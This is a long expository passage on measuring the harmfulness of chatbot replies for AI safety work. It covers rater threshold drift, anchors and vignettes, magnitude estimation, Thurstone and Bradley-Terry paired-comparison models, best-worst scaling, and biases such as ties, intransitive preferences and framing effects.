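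A more important limit is that the shift can run in the opposite direction. Research on tasks such as airport screening and radiology mostly finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They tested 60 people online with the coloured dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. When people were told after each answer whether it was right, they became less willing to call a dot blue. Without feedback, the same people became more willing. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case, so the change was in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

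Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Some of that caution can outlast the feedback. In a second experiment, with 48 people and rounded or bumpy shapes, those who started with feedback stayed close to the narrower definition they had just learned and did not widen the category after the feedback stopped.

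Albrecht and Spektor found a similar bias in a small neural network that they trained on correctly labelled sequences. When they tested it on data in which about one item in six belonged to the rarer category, it identified only 61% of those items. This result fits the idea that learning from errors favours the common category, but the network was tiny and classified numbers, so it is weak evidence about language models that act as raters.

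A developer can't assume that raters become too strict when harm is rare. Raters who get no feedback may start flagging milder replies, while raters who are constantly checked against known answers may miss real harm. Many labeling projects check raters' answers on some items but give no feedback on others.

If raters become stricter as harmful replies become rarer, their ratings can understate progress. Suppose an old model's 1,000 replies include 100 clearly harmful and 100 borderline ones, and raters flag all the clearly harmful replies and 20% of the borderline ones, 120 in total. A new model gives only 10 clearly harmful replies and the same number of borderline ones. With an unchanged threshold, raters would flag 30 replies, a fall of 75%. If they instead flag half of the borderline replies, the total would be 60, a fall of only 50%. A filter trained on these stricter labels would also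 block more borderline text, so the product would refuse more harmless requests.

A rising standard is sometimes justified. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has declined. A developer may well want to hold a better model to a higher standard, but it should change the policy openly, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the raters changed.

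### Keeping the context constant

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the old and new models' replies into the same batch. Any shift in the raters' thresholds then affects both models, and the comparison between them stays fair. Shuffling doesn't make the rate itself reliable, because raters may still apply a different threshold to this month's batch than to last month's.

The developer can keep the share of harmful replies constant by adding replies that it already knows to be harmful. The constant groups in the experiments of Levari and colleagues, whose answers didn't drift, are evidence that this works when nothing else changes. If 2% of 1,000 new replies are harmful, keeping the share at a tenth takes about 89 extra harmful replies, and keeping it at a third takes 470. The developer must exclude these extra replies when calculating the model's harm rate, and raters have to read more disturbing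 text than the model now produces.

Another option is to stretch the range. Albrecht and Spektor report that in Levari's 2022 follow-up, making the rarer category more extreme as it became rarer reduced or removed the shift. The formula shows why. In the later batch of nine replies above, replacing the reply of severity 9 with one of severity 17 lowers R for the reply of severity 5 from 0.5 to 0.25. F is still 0.75, so the average is 0.5 again and the rating returns to 4. In practice, the developer would not know w or the severities exactly, and could easily stretch the range too far and make raters too lenient.

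Anchor items, whose severity the developer knows or has agreed on, are more predictable. The reply of severity 4 got 5.5 in the mild batch and 2.75 in the grave one. If both batches also contain one anchor of severity 1 and one of severity 10, the ratings become 4 and 3. The anchors give the batches the same range, which removes most of the gap. The remaining one-point gap comes from the reply's rank, because the grave batch still has more replies that are worse than it. More anchors, spread across the scale, would narrow the gap further.

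Repeating anchors through a batch can also reveal drift. A rater who gives the same reply a 2 in the morning and a 3 in the afternoon has moved their threshold, and an analyst can correct the ratings in between. Raters may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, so it's safer to use several texts of similar severity. Kennedy and colleagues used their anchors to separate raters from texts, but did not test whether anchors stop a rater's threshold from moving during a session. Anchors can also link ratings to a scale built from comparisons.

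In one experiment, Birnbaum took a simpler precaution by telling students to read the entire list before rating anything. This should keep them from rating the early items before they have seen the full range, but it can't make ratings from two different lists comparable.

### Benchmarks and vignettes

Developers can also print examples on the scale itself. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* had 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania rate the wrongness of acts from 0 to 100 on a scale marked with six crimes: a noise disturbance (1), an assault with a lead pipe that causes injury (10), a stabbing that causes injury (20), a fatal stabbing (35), a rape resulting in death (50), and a bomb that kills 20 people (70). A student who rated an act above 35 was therefore calling it worse than a fatal stabbing. The study didn't compare these ratings with those from a plain scale,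 so it shows that the format is practical but not how much it helps.

Survey researchers face a harder version of the problem, because each person rates something that nobody else can see, such as their own happiness or health. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* asks how confident we can be that two people who both call themselves 7 out of 10 happy are equally happy. One remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fictional person whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. The analyst then interprets each person's self-rating relative to their ratings of the vignettes.

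Gary King and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2004. In their surveys, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to the fictional people described in the survey, and correcting for this reversed the order of the two countries.

For harm, the vignettes could be three fixed chatbot replies of increasing severity. If one rater scores them 1, 2 and 3 and gives a new reply a 2, while another scores them 2, 3 and 4 and gives the new reply a 3, both have rated it level with the middle vignette and may agree about how harmful it is. Comparing ratings with the vignettes also works for raters who space their thresholds unevenly, which adding or subtracting a constant can't correct, provided that they don't give two vignettes the same score.

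The method assumes that each rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for everything else, and that all raters perceive the vignettes as equally severe. The second assumption is doubtful for harm, given the sensitivities Sachdeva and colleagues found. If a vignette contains a racist insult, a Black rater's high score for it may reflect a real difference in perceived harm, which the correction would remove. Vignettes on several topics would at least show whether a rater is stricter about everything or only some kinds of harm.

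### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, where researchers used it to measure sensations such as loudness and brightness. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), several decades after Louis Thurstone scaled crimes from pairwise comparisons. Police officers, judges and students in Philadelphia assigned numbers to offences in proportion to their seriousness, and Sellin and Wolfgang turned these numbers into weights for an index of delinquency. The National Survey of Crime Severity later used the method with about 60,000 Americans, with a bicycle theft set at 10 as the benchmark. The crimes marked on the Pennsylvania students' scale come from that survey.

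The precedent shows that ordinary people can do the task on a large scale. Related rating scales can correct misleading differences between groups. Chituc and Scholl (2025), in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, found in four experiments that women reported more intense anger than men on ordinary labelled scales, but not on a general Labeled Magnitude Scale. The top of that scale is the strongest experience of any kind that a person can imagine, so it doesn't depend on what "very angry" means to them. On the ordinary scale, a person who feels everything more strongly may also need a stronger feeling before calling it "very intense", and the two effects can cancel out.

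These numbers are harder to handle than ratings. Because the scale has no upper limit, one person can dominate an average. If two raters call a reply twice as bad as the benchmark and a third calls it a hundred times as bad, the ordinary average is 34.7. Analysts therefore usually take the geometric mean, the cube root of 2 × 2 × 100, which is 7.4. The geometric mean fails if anyone answers 0, as a rater reasonably might for a harmless reply, because the product becomes 0. Many people also find ratios difficult and may fall back on round numbers, in which case they are in effect using a rating scale with unusual points.

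It's also doubtful that the answers are true ratios. On the scale with the six crimes, a bomb that kills 20 people scores only twice as high as one fatal stabbing. Sellin and Wolfgang's index added up the weights of the injuries, deaths and thefts in an event, so 20 deaths would count 20 times as much as one. Critics have long objected to adding the weights this way. Birnbaum's students didn't simply add or average either. When he asked them how wrong it would be to do two things, such as pocketing the tip and poisoning the dog, their ratings shifted towards the worse of the two. A developer who scores each harmful passage in a long reply and adds up the scores may therefore get a total that nobody would give the whole reply.

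A benchmark does help with setting a cut-off. If the developer chooses a benchmark reply that its policy only just prohibits, any score above 1 means that the rater finds the new reply worse than something already prohibited. But raters have to agree on how severe the benchmark is. A rater who finds it twice as severe as others do will score every other reply half as high, and so will look lenient even if everyone agrees on how severe those replies are.

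## How comparisons are turned into a scale of severity

When many raters compare the same two replies, the split in their votes shows roughly how far apart the replies are in severity, even though no rater gives either reply a number. Louis Thurstone worked out how to measure such distances in the 1920s, and he soon used the method to compare the seriousness of crimes.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone (1927) gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs (19 × 18 / 2) of 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, arson and homicide. The students underlined the offence in each pair that they considered more serious. If two offences seemed equally serious, they still had to underline one, even as a guess.

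This gave a percentage for each pair. For example, 75.4% of the students considered forgery more serious than bootlegging (the illegal sale of alcohol). Thurstone reasoned that the more lopsided the vote, the further apart the two crimes are in severity. If 90% of people say that crime A is worse than crime B, and only 55% say that B is worse than crime C, then A and B are further apart than B and C.

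The percentages can't be used as distances on the scale because they can't be added. Suppose 80% of people consider A worse than B, and 80% consider B worse than C. Each result is 30 points above an even split, so adding them would imply that 110% of people consider A worse than C.

### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's solution was the law of comparative judgment, which he set out in full in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). People judge inconsistently. The same student may find forgery slightly worse on Monday than on Tuesday, so the law gives each item a mean severity S and a spread σ, the standard deviation of the severities that people perceive in it on different occasions. An ambiguous item has a larger spread than a clear one.

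On any one occasion, the severities that a person perceives in items 1 and 2 are random draws from two normal distributions (bell curves). The person picks item 1 if its draw is larger, so the answer shows only whether the difference between the draws is positive or negative. This difference also has a normal distribution. Its mean is S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation is

σ₁₂ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

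Here r is the correlation between the two draws. It is positive if a person in a harsh mood finds both items worse than usual, and negative if one item makes the other look milder by contrast. Thurstone thought that r was close to zero for complex items such as handwriting samples, and he left it out of his calculations for crimes. The share of votes for item 1 is the part of the distribution that lies above zero:

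p = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / σ₁₂)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An analyst knows the share and wants the distance, so they use the formula in reverse:

S₁ − S₂ = σ₁₂ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for an even split, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%. With σ₁₂ as the unit, the vote of 75.4% puts forgery 0.69 above bootlegging.

Each of the 171 pairs gives one such distance, and the distances aren't perfectly consistent with one another. Thurstone first assumed that all offences had the same spread, and placed each one according to its average distance from the others. All four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence. He then estimated a separate spread for each offence.

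This let him check the scale against the votes. Seduction, then a crime that typically involved a false promise of marriage, had a mean severity of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438. Forgery had a mean severity of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The distance in standard deviations is

(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94

which corresponds to a share of 83%. In the actual vote, 82% of the students considered seduction worse. Many of the other predictions were even closer, though some were off by 6 or 7 points and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone was predicting the same votes from which he had built the scale, so some of this agreement was guaranteed. But 19 positions and 19 spreads are not many numbers for reproducing 171 percentages. In *The Measurement of Value* (1959), he described a stricter standard, which is that the theory should be able to reconstruct percentages that someone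 has erased from the table.

Thurstone admitted that the law describes one person judging the same pair many times, whereas he had one judgment of each pair from each of 266 people. If 75% of raters say that reply A is worse than reply B, they may all find the choice difficult and lean towards A, or three quarters may be certain that A is much worse and the rest just as certain that B is. The formula gives a distance of 0.67 in both cases. Thurstone considered it safe to treat a group like a single person unless prejudices for or against some feature of the items split the group. When raters judge harm, a joke about a religion could easily split them in this way. Thurstone later proposed having each person repeat their judgments to show whether the group had one peak of opinion or two.

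Differences in spread can also distort the distances, as Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). Suppose reply A is a mild remark, B is a plain insult, and C is a sarcastic comment that some people read as a joke. A has a mean severity of 0, while B and C both have a mean of 1. The spread is 0.5 for both A and B, but 1.5 for C. Then 92% of raters will say B is worse than A, but only 74% will say C is worse than A. An analyst who assumes equal spreads will conclude that C is less than half as far from A as B is, although B and C are actually the same distance from A.

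### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a different formula for the same purpose. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry unknowingly rediscovered in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and the chance that item 1 beats item 2 is

p = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

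If λ is the logarithm of π, this is the same as

log(p / (1 − p)) = λ₁ − λ₂

The distance between two items is the logarithm of the odds. For forgery and bootlegging, the odds are 0.754 / 0.246 = 3.07, and the distance is 1.12. Thurstone's 0.69 is smaller mainly because his unit is larger. The table compares the two distances for different vote splits.

| Share of votes | Thurstone's distance | Bradley-Terry distance | Ratio |
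|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 75.4% | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 2.0 |

For moderate majorities, the two scales differ by a nearly constant factor, like miles and kilometres. They diverge when the vote is almost unanimous.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If people pick A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, the model predicts they will pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal spreads predicts 91%. It would take a great many votes to tell these predictions apart, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* (Linacre, 2002) applied the Bradley-Terry model to schoolchildren's votes on 13 crimes, which Thurstone had collected, and the new scores fell almost on a straight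 line when plotted against Thurstone's.

The two models imply different accounts of how a rater perceives severity. Suppose a reply makes many small impressions on the rater. If the perceived severity is the average of these impressions, it follows a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest single impression, it follows one of three other distributions, all of which lead to the Bradley-Terry model. A rater who judges a long reply by its worst sentence would fit the strongest-impression account better. But because the two models make similar predictions, a good fit isn't evidence for either account.

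### Why the harm threshold drops out

Raters' harm thresholds affect their yes/no labels but not their comparisons, and the mathematics of the Rasch model shows why. In this model, the log-odds that a rater flags reply A as harmful are θ_A − α, where θ_A is the reply's severity and α is the rater's threshold. Suppose a rater labels A and B separately and flags only one of them. Hamilton and colleagues go through the derivation for two candidates who take the same test, and for replies it gives

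odds that the flagged reply is A = e^(θ_A − α) / e^(θ_B − α) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The threshold cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. For example, two raters with thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5 might each judge a reply of severity 3 and a reply of severity 2. The first rater flags the worse reply alone 31% of the time and the milder one alone 11% of the time. For the second rater, the figures are 39% and 14%. When either rater flags exactly one reply, it is the worse one 73% of the time.

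In a direct comparison, the rater has to decide only whether reply A is worse than reply B, not whether A is bad enough to count as harmful. This should also help when a rater's threshold for harm shifts during the work. Hada and colleagues, who built a dataset of offensive Reddit comments, argue that raters who have become numb to offensive language can still tell which of two comments is more offensive, even if neither seems very offensive to them any more.

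The thresholds cancel only if the rater applies the same one to both replies. The ratios that Sachdeva and colleagues estimated make this doubtful. If the median Black rater's ratio of 1.42 also held in comparisons, this rater would pick a comment about Black people as worse than an equally hateful one about white people 59% of the time. A comparison removes only what affects both replies equally, so real differences in how raters perceive harm remain.

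### When the scale contradicts a vote

In Thurstone's data, 56% of the students considered homicide more serious than rape. Yet rape came out at the top of the scale, because the scale also used the votes on the other pairs, and rape did better than homicide against the other 17 offences.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies.

| | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Z | Total |
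|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | – | 56 | 70 | 126 |
| Reply Y | 44 | – | 90 | 134 |
| Reply Z | 30 | 10 | – | 40 |

More raters pick X than Y as the worse of the two, but Y beats Z by a wider margin than X does. The only information the Bradley-Terry model takes from the votes is how many times each item won. If raters compared every pair equally often, the item with the most wins ranks first, which here is Y. The model places Y 0.12 above X and predicts that 53% of raters will pick Y as worse than X, although only 44% did.

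Thurstone thought that the contradiction between homicide and rape might be due to chance. Among 266 students with no overall preference, one side or the other would get at least 56% about one time in twenty. Alternatively, judgments of homicide's severity may have varied more than those of rape, perhaps because some students pictured a planned murder and others a fight that went wrong. That variation would have reduced homicide's votes against milder offences without lowering its average severity.

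If a developer has only a few votes on each pair, the scale is usually the better guide, because one odd vote has less influence on it. But if many raters have compared X and Y directly and the developer only wants to know which is worse, there is little reason to overrule their votes with a scale that also depends on comparisons with Z.

### A scale with no natural zero or unit

Both models use only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, and the analyst can put the zero anywhere. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, so that all the other scores would be positive. The zero doesn't mean that the students considered vagrancy harmless. The scale would look the same whether they wanted to legalise half of the offences on the list or punish all of them severely.

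Because the scale has no true zero, comparisons also can't detect a change of opinion that affects every item equally. In *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* (Thurstone, 1931), 240 schoolchildren in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 types of offender about a week before they saw a film about a gambler, and again the morning after. After the film, they judged the gambler to be a much more serious offender relative to the others. If the film had made them stricter about all 13 by the same amount, their comparisons would not have changed. *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (Stone, 2000) repeated the 1927 study and again set vagrancy at zero. For the same reason, it can't show whether students have become more lenient overall.

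No score on the scale therefore marks the harm threshold, even if every reply in the batch is only slightly rude. The scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons also lack a harm threshold.

The scale's unit is arbitrary because Thurstone measured distances in standard deviations of the raters' inconsistency. The same two items are therefore further apart when raters are more consistent. Suppose two replies differ by 1 in severity, and the difference that raters perceive has a standard deviation of 1. Then 84% of raters will pick the worse reply. If tired raters are twice as inconsistent, only 69% will pick it, and the distance on the scale falls from 1 to 0.5, even though neither the replies nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

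The children in Mendota showed a mild version of this effect. The spread of the 13 scores on the second occasion was 0.95 times the spread on the first. Thurstone assumed that the children had become slightly bored and were answering more carelessly, so he stretched the second set of scores to match the first. He called the stretching factor "a measurement of boredom". The correction relies on most of the crimes keeping their real positions. A developer who compares scales from two teams of raters has the same problem and needs some replies that both teams have judged.

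### Votes that are nearly unanimous

Thurstone's method infers the distance between two items from how much raters disagree about them, so if they all agree, the distance is infinite. Among 100 raters, one extra vote that turns an even split into 51 to 49 adds 0.025 to the distance, while one that turns 98 to 2 into 99 to 1 adds 0.27, about eleven times as much. Thurstone warned that a share of 99% is less reliable than one of 55%, and his formula for weighting the votes gives the 55% share nearly nine times as much weight.

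Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated 1,000 experiments with known scores to compare ways of handling unanimous votes. The standard method, which looks for the scores that make the observed votes most likely, put the items too far apart on average. Leaving out the unanimous pairs put them too close together. Setting a maximum distance also introduces a bias. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend adding a prior, an assumption about how large distances usually are. This reduced the bias in their simulations, but the distance for a unanimous pair then comes partly from the assumption.

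The problem is worse when a whole group of items always wins. Suppose a batch contains ten insults and ten sets of bomb-making instructions, and every rater considers all the instructions worse than all the insults. The votes can then show which insults are worst and which instructions are worst, but any sufficiently large gap between the two groups fits the data about equally well. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite scores, which is that no matter how the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other.

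When two replies are far apart in severity, the analyst can add replies of intermediate severity, because raters will disagree about neighbouring ones. The analyst then adds up the short distances to get the long one. But the errors in the short distances add up too, and in simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, scores became less certain the further an item was from the one fixed at zero. For items that are very far apart, they suggest showing raters two pairs at once and asking which pair differs more. Comparisons thus measure small differences in harm well, but are poor at measuring large ones, such as the difference between an insult and a bomb recipe.

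### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair is practical for 19 offences but not for thousands of replies. Best-worst scaling collects more information per question by showing the rater a small set of items, usually four, and asking which has the most of some quality and which has the least. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) credits the method to Jordan Louviere, who developed it in 1991.

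Suppose a rater sees replies A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most harmful and D as the least. A is then worse than B, C and D, and both B and C are worse than D, which settles every pair except B and C. Picking the most and least harmful of n items settles 2n − 3 pairs. That is all three pairs in a set of three and five of six in a set of four, but only 17 of 45 in a set of ten, which would also take much longer to read. The five results from a set of four give less information than five separate comparisons, because a rater who misreads A and wrongly picks it as the most harmful can get up to three of them wrong at once.

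*Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2016) builds the sets by drawing items at random, with each item appearing about equally often and no set repeated. It recommends making one and a half to two times as many sets as there are items. Hada and colleagues followed this procedure for their 6,000 Reddit comments, making 12,000 sets of four. Comparing all pairs would have taken almost 18 million questions. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgments. Because each comment was compared directly with at most 24 others, its position relative to most of the dataset is inferred from indirect comparisons.

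The usual score is a simple count:

score = share of times chosen as most harmful − share of times chosen as least harmful

A comment that raters choose as the most offensive in 30 of 48 judgments and as the least offensive in 6 gets a score of 30/48 − 6/48 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1. According to Kiritchenko and Mohammad, this counting method gives results similar to those of more elaborate statistical models. When they scored English words and phrases by how positive the terms were, more than 90% of judgments agreed with the order of two terms whose scores were at least 0.4 apart. The smallest difference in score that people could reliably perceive was about 0.08.

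A score of zero on this scale is the average for the items compared, not the threshold of harm. Each answer picks one item as most harmful and one as least harmful, so the scores average exactly 0 if all items appear equally often. Hada and colleagues deliberately included extra comments with strongly negative or agitated words, so their zero probably marks a more offensive comment than it would in a random sample from Reddit.

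The counts also depend on the rest of the pool. If raters were perfectly consistent and the sets of four came at random from a large pool, an item's score would be

F³ − (1 − F)³

where F is the share of the pool that is milder. The first term is the chance that the three other items in the set are all milder, and the second is the chance that they are all worse. This formula contains only the item's rank. An insult that is worse than 90% of the pool scores 0.73. If the developer then doubles the pool by adding bomb recipes, the insult is worse than only 45% of it, and its score falls to −0.08, although raters think exactly what they thought before. The score also says little about how extreme the worst items are, since anything worse than 99% of the pool scores at least 0.97. When the pool changes, or when some items have met harsher competition than others, fitting a model such as Bradley-Terry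 is safer than counting, because it takes into account which items each one was up against.

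## Where comparisons of harm mislead

A scale built from comparisons treats each vote as evidence that a rater perceived a difference in severity. But raters have to vote even if they see no difference in harm, or can't say which harm is worse because the two are so different. They may also vote on something other than harm, such as a reply's tone.

### Pairs with no real difference

Jigsaw, a Google team whose software helps publishers moderate comments, used to ask people whether single comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. People found this hard because they saw no context, and each had their own standard for toxicity. Majority votes hid these differences. For a later competition on the data-science site Kaggle, Jigsaw switched to comparisons. Expert raters saw pairs drawn from about 14,000 comments and marked the more harmful one by their own standards. Competitors wrote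 programs that scored every comment, and Jigsaw ranked the programs by how often their scores agreed with the raters' choices.

Jigsaw found that raters agreed much more when one comment was obviously worse, but often chose at random when neither was toxic. Such pairs are common in ordinary data. If 3.66% of replies are harmful, as in the data of Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 93% of random pairs contain two harmless replies.

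Random votes do little damage when many people judge each pair, since an even split correctly puts the two replies close together. If only one person judges each pair, every random vote records a difference that nobody saw. Random votes also limit the score any model can get. *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022) reports that the winning model agreed with Jigsaw's raters 81.39% of the time. The true share of random votes is unknown, but if it were 37% and the raters agreed completely on the rest, even a perfect model would score about the same.

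Das and colleagues also checked the 100 pairs on which their best single model contradicted the raters most strongly. They judged the rater wrong in 68 cases and the model wrong in 3. In the other 29, they judged the two comments equally toxic, so neither choice was correct. This sample probably exaggerates how often raters err, because a rater's slip on an obvious pair produces a strong contradiction.

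Raters vary in how large a difference they need to see before they choose one reply over the other, which complicates the obvious remedy of letting them call a tie. Suppose reply A is slightly worse than reply B, that the difference raters perceive averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that they call a tie when it is smaller than some minimum.

| Rule | A is worse | Tie | B is worse | A's share, ignoring ties |
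|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties allowed | 69% | – | 31% | 69% |
| Tie if below 0.25 | 60% | 17% | 23% | 73% |
| Tie if below 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 82% |

All of these raters perceive the replies the same way, but discarding the ties makes A and B look further apart, especially for raters who call many ties. Counting a tie as half a vote for each reply gives A 69% in the second row and 62% in the third, which makes the replies look too close in the third. An analyst therefore has to estimate the minimum difference along with the scores. Allowing ties brings back a personal threshold, much like the one that comparisons were supposed to remove. A plain tie also doesn't show whether both replies are harmless or both terrible, so a developer may want a separate button for each.

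Raters may not call a tie even when they can. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open language models as judges. The models compared pairs of replies that followed every formatting instruction but differed in style, and they had the option of calling a tie. Depending on the model, they did so in only 2 to 7% of cases. When the same models scored the replies separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of cases. Equal scores were easy to reach because both replies deserved top marks, but the low rate of ties is still striking.

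### Harms of different kinds

Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, returned to Thurstone's study of crimes. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, replicated both studies with 80 students. For each of the 45 pairs of ten offences, the students picked the more serious one and estimated how much more serious it was. The average votes fitted a Thurstone scale extremely well, and the scale resembled the two earlier ones.

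In the individual answers, Borg found distinct subgroups of students who sorted the offences into sets whose seriousness they could not compare with one another. About 69% of the averaged data mixed the answers of such subgroups. Borg concluded that the scales of Thurstone and Coombs describe a population, so they need not describe any person in it. A developer can't infer from a well-fitting scale that raters share one idea of severity.

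A small example shows how averaging can hide disagreement. One reply reveals somebody's home address, another contains a racist insult, and a third gives false medical advice. Three equally large groups of raters rank them from worst to mildest:

| Group | Worst | Middle | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address | Insult | Advice |
| 2 | Insult | Advice | Address |
| 3 | Advice | Address | Insult |

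Two thirds of the raters consider the address worse than the insult, two thirds consider the insult worse than the advice, and two thirds consider the advice worse than the address. The majority's choices are intransitive because they form a cycle. Each reply receives half of the votes in its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally harmful.

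One person's choices can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose a rater picks the reply with the more dangerous instructions, but picks the ruder one if the difference in danger is too small to notice. Reply X is the most dangerous and the most polite, Z is the least dangerous and the rudest, and Y is in between on both. The rater picks Y over X and Z over Y because the differences in danger are too small to notice, but picks X over Z because that difference is noticeable.

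A rater can produce circles without mixing two criteria. If a rater tosses a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple, a quarter of triples will be circular. In a separate test on general chatbot replies, Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a larger one. A developer can check which triples are circular. If most of them mix different kinds of harm, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

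Ratings can't be intransitive, since each reply gets one number, but equal ratings for unlike harms still need not mean equal severity.

Raters seem to find it easier to compare harms of the same kind. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue that people agree less about how to rank cases that involve different kinds of harm. For example, comparing the loss of four fingers with the death of 10,000 migratory birds is harder than comparing two injuries. In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein recalls that when six people rated personal injury cases on a limited scale of outrage, their collective judgment predicted that of another six well, and that demographic groups largely agreed.

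A developer can build a separate scale for each kind of harm and check whether different groups of raters produce the same scale. If a single score must cover both insults and leaked addresses, someone still has to decide how to weigh one against the other. It is better to make that decision openly in the policy than to let it depend on the mix of raters.

### Asking which reply is less bad

People don't always treat asking which of two replies is more harmful as equivalent to asking which is less harmful, although the two questions are logically the same. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) showed 593 people pairs of wrongs, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. Some people chose which case deserved more punishment, others chose which deserved less, and both groups could answer "equal". People chose "equal" more often when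 they were asked which case deserved less punishment.

Another of their experiments illustrates how large the order effect in ratings can be. On a scale from 0 to 10, 1,168 people recommended punishments for sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Those who judged Louis CK first gave Weinstein 2.9 points more on average, and 6% of them gave both men the same punishment. Among those who judged Weinstein first, the gap was 2.1 points and 17% gave both the same punishment.

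The experiments in *Reluctance to Downplay* support the idea that people fear seeming to excuse the lesser wrong. The effect was larger for judgments that reflect on a person's moral character and for wrongs that seem especially important to condemn. Observers' judgments of character followed a similar pattern, so people may have a social reason to avoid downplaying.

To identify the better reply for training a reward model, it is safer to ask raters which reply is more harmful and reverse the answer than to ask which is less harmful. The wording probably matters most for grave material, where raters may feel uncomfortable marking either reply as the acceptable one. If the developer doesn't allow ties, a rater who would have answered "equal" has to choose on some other basis, and the data won't show that this happened.

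Best-worst scaling asks raters to pick both the most harmful and the least harmful item in a set. The experiments on moral judgment didn't test this format, and picking the least harmful of four items may feel different from downplaying one of two. An analyst can check for a difference between the two kinds of pick by calculating how well raters agree on each.

### Judging replies together or apart

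Seeing a second reply can also change what a rater notices about the first. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the smaller one. The reversal was statistically significant, but the difference among students who saw only one dictionary was not.

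Hsee attributes this to some features being hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. People therefore rely mainly on the cover when they see one dictionary, and give more weight to the number of entries when they can compare two.

The effect extends to judgments about fairness. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study of ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, 75% found it more acceptable to receive $600 while the neighbour received $800 than for both to receive $500. When they rated each settlement separately, 71% found the equal split more acceptable.

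The same could happen with harmful replies. Suppose reply A politely recommends a diet of 500 calories a day, and reply B recommends 1,500 calories and calls the user lazy. A rater who knows little about nutrition, rating each reply on its own, may give B the worse rating, because the insult is obvious and they can't tell that 500 calories is too few. If they see the replies side by side, they will notice that A allows only a third as many calories and may decide that A is more harmful.

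Such changes can also occur because people judge a single case against others of its kind, as they probably did with the prank and the war crime. Sunstein and colleagues studied this by giving 1,035 jury-eligible people in Texas pairs of lawsuits against large companies. In each pair, one case involved a physical injury, such as a child needing hospital treatment after a safety cap failed, and the other involved a financial loss, such as a leasing agency buying repainted cars as new. People judged one case alone, then judged the second in comparison with it. Some rated how much punishment the company deserved, and others set punitive damages in dollars.

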